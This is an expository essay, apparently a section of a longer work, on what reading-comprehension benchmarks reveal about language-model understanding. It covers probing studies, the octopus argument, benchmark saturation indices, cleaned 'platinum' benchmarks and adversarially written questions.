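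"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when asked whether something was an example. The paper reports this last failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem with a rhyme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

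*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. The post also complains that the study's rescaling inflates the results, and halves all the failure rates to undo it. Halving is right for classification but wrong for the other two tasks, whose rates the study had not doubled.

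The study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence that these seven models could apply a concept, but it doesn't show how much stronger that evidence would be for a person. Newer models have since replaced all seven and could fail much less often.

The argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. A few good answers, like a good cloze score, are evidence of wider ability only if the reader's mistakes tend to occur together the way people's do.

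### Building a model of the situation

In psychology, the most influential account of reading is the construction–integration model, which goes back to Walter Kintsch's work in the 1980s. As Sugawara and colleagues describe it, a reader represents a text at three levels:

- The *surface structure* consists of the words and the grammar.
- The *textbase* consists of the statements the text makes and the local links between them, for example that "she" is the princess mentioned a sentence earlier.
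- The *situation model* is a coherent picture of what is going on, which the reader puts together from the text and from background knowledge. It covers time, space, causes, intentions and objects.

Sugawara and colleagues define comprehension as creating the situation model that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge. They illustrate the levels of comprehension with a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A reader needs only the surface structure to say who climbed out. Asking where she went after escaping should test the textbase, but a reader could find the answer by just looking for a place. Saying what would have happened if her mother had been awake requires the reader to imagine a different course of events. They conclude that most existing tests hardly reach this level.

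*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that test makers have looked for difficult questions when they should have looked for important ones. It compares them to a sprinter who trains by copying whatever gym exercises look hard. Question writers also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even if a machine might not know it. Dunietz and colleagues would instead decide in advance what every reader of a story should know, and ask about all of it. Drawing on psychological research, they would ask where things are, when events happen, what causes them, and why the characters act as they do.

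Here are such questions for the story about Anna and the key:

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Where is the key when the pedlar knocks? | In the clock on the wall |
| Space | Where is the pedlar while Anna reaches for the clock? | Outside, behind the closed door |
| Time | Did Anna hide the key before or after she learned what the goose eats? | Before |
| Cause | Why can't Anna simply go and get some flour? | Her father locked the store |
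| Motive | Why does Anna fetch the key? | To get flour for the hungry goose |
| Motive | Why does she make the pedlar wait outside? | Her father told her to let nobody in |

"Why" questions have many possible answers, so Dunietz and colleagues treat them as comparisons. The question about Anna's motive becomes "Why did she fetch the key rather than leave it in the clock?" A full answer covers both possibilities. With the key she can open the store, take some flour and feed the goose, but without it the goose stays hungry. She prefers the first outcome because she feels sorry for the goose. In their own example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. The explanation ends with the general knowledge that most dogs would rather not get rained on.

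The gap in the last sentence of Anna's story ("She opened the back of the \_\_\_\_\_") tests only the first row of the table. A reader could fill in "clock" while believing that Anna meant to run away with the key, or that the pedlar was standing next to her. A cloze question can also test motives, as in "She wanted to give the goose some \_\_\_\_\_", but a program that chooses gaps by word type will produce such a question only by chance.

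Dunietz and colleagues tried their approach on two stories from the RACE exam benchmark. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions, asking for each piece of information in at least two ways. They gave the questions to XLNet, the program that had tied with practised readers on SQuAD and scored about 82% on RACE. Two colleagues without technical degrees provided the human scores.

| | People | XLNet | Guessing |
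|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 96% | 37% | 15% |
| All versions of a question right | 93% | 20% | 4% |

XLNet's answers were inaccurate and inconsistent. It got both versions of a question right 20% of the time, not far above the roughly 14% (0.37²) expected if its results on the two versions were independent, given its 37% accuracy.

This was a pilot study with two stories and two human readers. The researchers also built many of the wrong options from the story's own words, which makes the questions harder for programs that look for matching text. Part of XLNet's drop from 82% may therefore come from trickier options rather than the choice of content. XLNet dates from 2019, and a recent model scores above 96% on RACE.

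If comprehension means building a situation model, a score above the human baseline on the Children's Book Test is weak evidence of it, because the questions rarely depend on causes or motives. Beating careful readers on questions like those of Dunietz and colleagues, asked about many stories and in several wordings, would be much stronger evidence. Sugawara and colleagues would still want to know how the machine got its answers. They want tests that rule out shortcuts and tasks in which the machine has to explain its answers, though they don't require it to read the way people do.

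### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for a situation model directly, often with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a language model. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that, in models trained only on text, probes could read the changing states of objects described in simple texts. The models' internal representations of these states also influenced what the models wrote next, which suggests that the models were using them.

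Kim and Schuster later found that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases, so the evidence was weaker than it first looked. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) discuss this criticism in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*.

In a more demanding experiment, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model then had to complete "Box 1 contains the". If it had kept an up-to-date picture of all seven boxes, a probe should have been able to find where every object was. For the model CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time about the objects mentioned, against 12% by chance. Probes that looked only for the contents of the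 box in question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only when it reached the question. (A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the missing picture of the other boxes is less certain than the presence of the right one.)

Tang and colleagues also found that when an instruction removed an object from a box, the model marked the object itself as gone, whichever box it came from. This shortcut is harmless if each object appears only once, as in the original test. But if Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removing the one in Box 0 should make the model treat the one in Box 3 as gone too. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 56% of such cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. Erasing the internal mark brought the missing pill back in almost three-quarters of these failures,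 which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

Similar models do very well on ordinary-looking stories. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short narratives about someone tidying a room and moving objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. Their 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object ended up. People got 75.3% right when they named the place and 79.3% when they chose between two continuations. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects with invented words, or with unlikely ones such as "justice" and "volcano", changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they weren't just guessing where such objects usually go.

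This human baseline was hurried because the researchers wanted to measure what people keep track of during normal reading, not what they can work out with pen and paper. They don't claim that the models have human-level comprehension, and they cite a 2025 study in which much larger models did worse than people at finding plot holes.

Motives depend on what characters know as well as on where things are. The pedlar, for instance, arrived after Anna had hidden the key and doesn't know where it is. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), earlier researchers could read a character's beliefs from a model's internal states and change the model's answers by altering those states. The paper cites philosophers who say that, to count as a belief, an internal state should also be accurate, cohere with other states, work the same way across subjects,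 and guide what the model does.

Evidence from inside a model can show that it represents who is where, or who knows what, and that its answer depends on this representation. That rules out the simplest kind of word matching. But tracking objects is only a small part of a situation model, and someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world won't find this evidence sufficient.

### Linking words to the world

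Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. For example, the sentence "Open the window!" might be paired with the speaker's wish to have a certain window open. Understanding an expression, on this definition, means recovering the intention behind it, which usually concerns something outside language, such as the window. A language model in their sense trains only on text, which contains the expressions but not the intentions paired with them. They conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

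"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. The paper illustrates this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict very accurately how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without raising suspicion. But then she writes that a bear is chasing her, and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

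On this view, no score on a text-only test is enough to show comprehension. Bender and Koller are even suspicious of very high scores. They write that if a system's score exceeds the rate at which people agree with one another, the test probably contains statistical patterns unrelated to meaning. That can happen, but very high scores can have other explanations. Researchers who practised on SQuAD also beat the crowdworkers' score, and they obviously understood the paragraphs.

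The prediction about the bear has held up less well than the argument about meaning. In 2019 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the islander's question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot will give sensible advice. Developers now train chatbots on much more than plain text, so that advice doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the octopus a poor guide to what such systems can do.

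In one reply, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the definition of meaning. They note that "justice" has no object to point at, and that we understand "aphid-sized accordion" though none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be bigger than a house. It would still be a stamp because of its role, which is to pay for delivering a letter. They argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from such relations to other concepts, and that text contains plenty of information about these. On this view, the octopus would be like people before chemistry, who couldn't have identified water by its composition but still meant something by "water".

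Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. Their argument is more convincing for "justice" than for "coconut", because being able to recognise a coconut seems a large part of knowing the word.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but deny that the speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though all he has learned about him is wrong. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". In both cases, the word's history in a community of speakers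 connects it to the thing.

The text a language model trains on has the same history. Whether the model's own words refer then depends on whether it counts as a member of that community. Mandelkern and Linzen think the obvious objections to this are weak, but say they have no decisive argument for it.

If they are right, reference is too easy to be a test of comprehension, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which only count short sequences of words, produce meaningful text. One such model beat people on the preposition questions in the Children's Book Test, and nobody would say it comprehended the stories.

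Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from training on images or actions, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend. One of their tests is to show a system a photograph and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Many current models accept pictures and can attempt this, so the original argument no longer applies to them directly. Piantadosi and Hill mention evidence that training on images as well as text brings models' judgments closer to people's. But they thought the models of 2022 still lacked other things, such as the ability to simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings.

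A score on a text-only test would still not show whether a model had made the connection. One could test that by showing the model a picture of Anna's room and asking it to point to where the key is.

Researchers still disagree about these arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers who responded thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

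### Understating what systems can do

Critics of inflated claims about machines can also understate what machines can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, shows how often researchers cited the failures of old programs as if they applied to new ones. A common example was Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, which added a misleading sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. The strongest program they tested scored about 50 on the altered paragraphs, while people scored 89. By 2019 a small version of XLNet scored 77, closing more than two-thirds of the gap, yet papers continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

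Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Someone who reads about the newest models' successes alongside older models' weaknesses could easily conclude that the successes weren't real.

Researchers have also cited Bender and Koller's argument for more than it claims. One paper cited it as a finding that models succeed on language tests by exploiting biased patterns. Bowman replies that the argument alone doesn't support any prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language. By Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program that learned only from text would work without meaning, even if it had a rich internal model of the world and used it to interpret every sentence.

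Bowman worries that a company whose system visibly works has little reason to believe a researcher who says it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's warning that the system is harming people. Underestimating progress also leaves less time to prepare for its effects.

### Where the views part

Gardner and colleagues would say that a machine understood if it gave good answers to every question anyone could ask about any text. The philosopher John Searle had already objected to this kind of conclusion in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, even though the answers are perfect.

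No test contains every question, so for any real machine the disagreement about process is smaller than this example suggests. Tang and colleagues could predict the error with the two pills only because they had looked inside the model. A perfect score on the original benchmark would have hidden the problem. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has a reason to study the process, because it can help predict how the machine will answer questions nobody has asked yet.

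The dispute about reference is harder to settle by experiment. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and a test score is little evidence of that. Many users don't need to settle the question. A lawyer who wants a program to check a client's account of an accident needs to know whether the program gets the order of events, the causes and the motives right, and a good written test can measure that. A household robot that has to fetch the key from the clock would have to be tested with the actual clock.

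## What does it mean when a benchmark saturates?

By 2023, twenty systems ranked above people on RACE, the reading test from Chinese school exams, and the best was almost 20 points ahead, according to Declerck and colleagues. Researchers often call a benchmark like this saturated, but they use the word in three different ways. It can mean that the best system has passed the human score, that its score is close to the highest that errors and ambiguities in the test allow, or that the best systems score too closely for the test to show which is better.

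Systems often beat the human score, bunch together and reach the ceiling at around the same time, but not always. Scores on RACE rose nearly 20 more points after a system first beat people, so the test was still useful for comparing systems. Scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling. On LiveBench, a general benchmark whose questions are regularly replaced, the top five models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%.

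Definitions of saturation vary. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, chart "benchmark saturation" by how close systems have come to the human score. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. By that rule, a test on which most models score between 81% and 99% is saturated, even though their scores could easily be used to rank them.

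### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top systems' scores are statistically alike and also close to the ceiling. If the scores are alike but the ceiling is still some way off, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of system may yet pull ahead. Their index of saturation compares the score of the best system, *s*₁, with that of the fifth best, *s*₅:

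index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If *m* is the number of questions that the formula counts, then

SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ).

The index is 1 when the two systems score the same, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when the index is 0.9 or more, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below 0.01.

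By default, *m* is √*n* rather than the actual number of questions, *n*, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This is because benchmarks differ enormously in size, and using *n* would almost automatically give the largest ones very low values.

Suppose the best system scores 96% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 95%. The index then depends almost entirely on *m*:

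| Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the default) | 2.9 points | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1,111 | 0.88 points | 1.14 | 0.27 | Low |
| 10,000 | 0.29 points | 3.41 | 0.00001 | Very low |

This benchmark falls just short of the "very high" label under the default. Counting all the questions puts it at the other end of the scale, and the one-point lead is then far larger than chance would normally produce.

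The middle row shows the case where many questions share a passage and the true standard error is three times the simple one, as on the reading benchmark in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions, so the one-point lead could be luck. There can be good reasons, then, to count fewer questions than a test contains, but researchers can estimate the right number from the data instead of taking the square root, which is only a rule of thumb.

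Counting every question doesn't make the labels reliable either. If five equally good systems took a test and their errors were independent, chance alone would put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average. That gap gives an index of 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the test can't separate the systems. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a similar problem. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92 by default. Counting all 500 problems would lower it to 0.14, even though the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The gap in standard errors is more informative than the label if it is calculated properly.

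Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their index depends on its settings. When they counted every question, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) kept the same label. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but not for judging whether a particular benchmark is highly saturated. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use the default settings and labels. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies them to seven writing benchmarks.

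The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached, which puts the best system at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500, although the models still miss about a fifth of the points.

### Which benchmarks saturate?

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. They are all text benchmarks and include several of the reading tests described earlier, such as LAMBADA, RACE, BoolQ and the second version of SQuAD, but not the Children's Book Test. This total depends on the labels, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

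Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, with the share rising from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their systems to a test that stays the same. Older tests were also designed to challenge much weaker systems, which may contribute to the trend.

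The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests being less saturated. This result is partly built into the index, because a larger *n* reduces the standard error even after the square root. Larger tests are still worth making, since more questions allow finer comparisons.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that it doesn't prevent saturation on its own. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, which is too few to show that hiding them doesn't help. Even if it halved the risk of saturation, from one in two to one in four, at least two of the four would be saturated about a quarter of the time. Hiding the questions is also meant to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

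### Are the last errors the machine's or the test's?

When a benchmark saturates, researchers need a different test to rank the leading systems. Saturation alone doesn't show that those systems have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test was valid and the scores are near the true ceiling. If the test contains shortcuts, every system can reach the ceiling without the ability the test was meant to measure. On the version of SNLI with planted code words, for instance, a program could get every answer right without understanding a sentence.

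Developers often assume that the few errors models still make on a saturated benchmark come from mistakes in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) by cleaning up samples of 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

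Three of the 15 were reading tests: the second version of SQuAD, DROP, and HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article.

| | HotpotQA | SQuAD, second version | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the sample | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Removed as faulty | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Share of the models' apparent errors due to the benchmark | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Fewest errors by any model after cleaning | 0 of 184 | 3 of 164 | 0 of 209 |

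On the SQuAD sample, the average model seemed to make 56 errors, but only about 10 remained after cleaning, so most of the apparent errors came from faulty answer keys or questions. Some of the supposedly unanswerable questions in SQuAD were nonsense. One was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had apparently made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question.

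These faults also affect comparisons with people. In 2021 the best system on this version of SQuAD scored 90.9 on exact match, four points above people. If about a third of the test questions are faulty, as in the sample, then even if the system got every sound question right, it must have matched the answer key on at least 73% of the faulty ones. Its whole lead could come from scoring 12 points higher than people on the faulty questions. This is plausible because systems on this ranking could train on tens of thousands of questions that workers had written in the same way, and so learn which answers the key usually contains.

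During the cleaning, however, nobody checked an answer in the key if every model gave it, so Vendrow and colleagues say they probably missed some faults. This also meant that a model could be excused for a wrong answer but could not lose credit for a lucky one.

Some real errors remained. When asked which of two events happened second, three models almost always named the first. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly put the Russian blockade of Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but then gave the blockade as its answer. On new questions of this form, each model was wrong more than 85% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but even the best models of 2026 made occasional mistakes on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues at Google collected for Humanity's First Exam.

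Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to fix such errors, because they usually abandon a benchmark once scores reach 90 to 95%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, or on MATH-500. It adds that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may leave out a benchmark to save money or make a model look better.

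### Harder tests

The usual response to saturation is to build a harder test. The makers of GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, thought the methods of the time could not solve it, but Kiela and colleagues report that it saturated within a year. GLUE's makers then helped to build SuperGLUE and asked other researchers to propose tasks for it. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, recall that most of the proposals had to be rejected because Google's BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021, systems had effectively saturated all eight main tasks that remained.

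Choosing tasks in this way guaranteed that people would start out ahead. Their lead in 2019 showed that BERT still did worse than people on some tasks, but it wasn't a fair measure of how far behind BERT was in general, because BERT did at least as well as people on most of the tasks that the makers had considered.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing tests will become more and more expensive. In their model, how well a question separates the leading systems is

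φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where θ is the difficulty of the question, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z* is how far developers or their models have already become familiar with the question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*, because a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't separate them. As *c* rises, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones, and only a few experts can write those. That the cost rises ever faster is an assumption of the model, although a reasonable one for subjects such as advanced physics.

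Most adults can follow a short story, and a test of that ability can't be made much harder without becoming a test of something else, such as specialist knowledge or the ability to read very long texts. A machine that does worse than experts on the harder test may still read ordinary stories as well as most people do. The harder test is therefore useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether they have the ability the old test was meant to measure.

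### Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to keep a test difficult is to have people write questions that current models get wrong. Dynabench, a website that Facebook and several universities set up for this purpose, works in rounds:

1. A person sees a passage and writes a question about it.
2. A model answers immediately, so the writer knows whether it was fooled.
3. If the model got the answer wrong, other people check that the question is sound.
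4. The researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and start again.

In the first two rounds on question answering, people wrote 36,406 questions, about a third of which fooled the model and passed the check. Kiela and colleagues estimate that each example in ANLI, a dataset built this way, cost about a dollar, compared with 50 cents for SNLI. As models improve, people need more attempts to fool them. In the later rounds of ANLI, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded.

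The main difficulty is that the questions are selected against one particular model. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, measured how much this matters. Crowdworkers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from children's stories, magazines, exams, books and Wikipedia. Half of the questions were ordinary ones. For the other half, the workers tried to fool a model called UnifiedQA. These are the scores on the questions that other workers judged valid:

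| | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| People, vote of three | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| UnifiedQA | 72.4% | 27.1% |
| DeBERTa, a different model | 87.2% | 73.8% |

Each question had four options, so UnifiedQA did barely better than guessing on the second set. It got some right because workers could submit a question after three failed attempts to fool it. Its low score doesn't show that it couldn't read, since it had answered 72.4% of the ordinary questions correctly. DeBERTa's score fell by 13.4 points and people's by only 3.3, so the questions were harder for models in general. But most of UnifiedQA's 45-point drop came from selecting questions it got wrong.

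Keeping only the questions that one model missed can also rank new systems in the wrong order, as Bowman and Dahl point out. Suppose model A answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and the test makers keep the 1,000 it missed. Model B also gets 90% of the original questions right, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it scores about 90% on the new test. Model C is better and misses only 500 of the original questions, but A missed all of those too, so C scores 50% on the new test. A developer could top the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes from A's, even if it makes just as many.

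Bowman and Dahl add that this method tends to remove the kinds of questions that the target model already handles well, even if they test essential reading skills. A later model could then lose one of those skills without anyone noticing. Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They recommend targeting several different models and testing systems on all earlier rounds and on ordinary benchmarks, but concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet.

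Tests whose questions are written to fool a model are good for finding weaknesses but poor for comparing machines with people. A comparison would need at least a human score on the same questions and a model that the question writers had not tried to fool. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues found that most Dynabench tasks had no human score.

### What would a sound benchmark need?

Bowman and Dahl think that test makers should deal with the faults of ordinary benchmarks directly. They propose four criteria:

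1. A good score should mean that a system does the task well across the whole range of language in the chosen kind of text.
2. The answers in the key should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between systems that matters.
4. The test should expose harmful social biases and not reward them.

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Part of the first criterion is that a system should be unable to get close to the human level without using the skills in question. If a reading test met this condition, a near-human score would be strong evidence of those skills. But Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to check whether a test meets it, and they say there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the task it stands for.

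The second criterion is hard to meet when people reasonably disagree. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" doesn't imply that Ed ate a sandwich, but some regulators have said it does. Test makers can discard such questions or accept more than one answer. If they keep these questions but accept only one answer, a system can learn from the training questions what people usually say, and so outscore a person who gives an honest opinion.

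The third criterion becomes expensive as systems improve. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does an improvement from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many questions. By the usual formula for independent scores, it takes about 12 times as many, because scores close to 100% also vary less by chance. That still means an increase from about 12,000 questions to 147,000 for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. (Comparing systems question by question can reduce both numbers.)

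Bowman and Dahl estimate that a test of 500,000 simple items, with ten people labelling each one, would cost more than a million dollars. Cleaning up an old test is cheaper but makes it smaller. The cleaned SQuAD sample has 164 questions, so a score of 98% on it has a standard error of about one point. The sample can show that a model still makes mistakes, but it is too small to rank models that make very few.

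### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

Each time machines pass a test, some critics say it never measured real understanding and propose another. People who take the results at face value see this as moving the goalposts. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, make this complaint about intelligence in general. They argue that AI has already reached the human level, and that a theory revised after every success to predict failure at the next step is dogma, not science.

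Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that an intelligent system would be expected to score well on benchmarks, but that good scores don't prove intelligence. A system can give the right answers for other reasons. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but hardly anyone would say this showed general intelligence. The three writers think the other side has moved the goalposts by redefining general intelligence as success on benchmarks.

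The reply is logically sound. "Anyone who understands the story can answer the questions" doesn't imply "anyone who can answer the questions understands the story." A critic can consistently treat failure as strong evidence against comprehension and success as weak evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system comprehends what it reads. Suppose also that a system that comprehends would pass a test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass half the time by using shortcuts. By Bayes' rule, a failure should lower the estimate to 9%, while a pass should raise it only to 66%.

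But passing a test should raise the estimate at least a little if failing it would have counted against comprehension. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into the processes behind it. These small increases can add up. If the system passes five such tests, and a system without comprehension would need an unrelated shortcut for each, the estimate should rise to 96%. If one shortcut works on all five, the later passes add almost nothing.

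Whether particular critics moved the goalposts depends on what they said before the machines succeeded. Jia and Liang published their experiment with misleading sentences on SQuAD six months before the systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score, so they didn't invent their objection afterwards. But the prediction that GLUE was beyond existing methods was wrong, and anyone who had relied on it should have been less confident in the next such prediction. A critic who is right about one test can still be wrong about the trend. To dismiss a whole series of passed tests as evidence of comprehension, critics would have to explain how a system without comprehension could have passed them all, and show that current systems do it that way.
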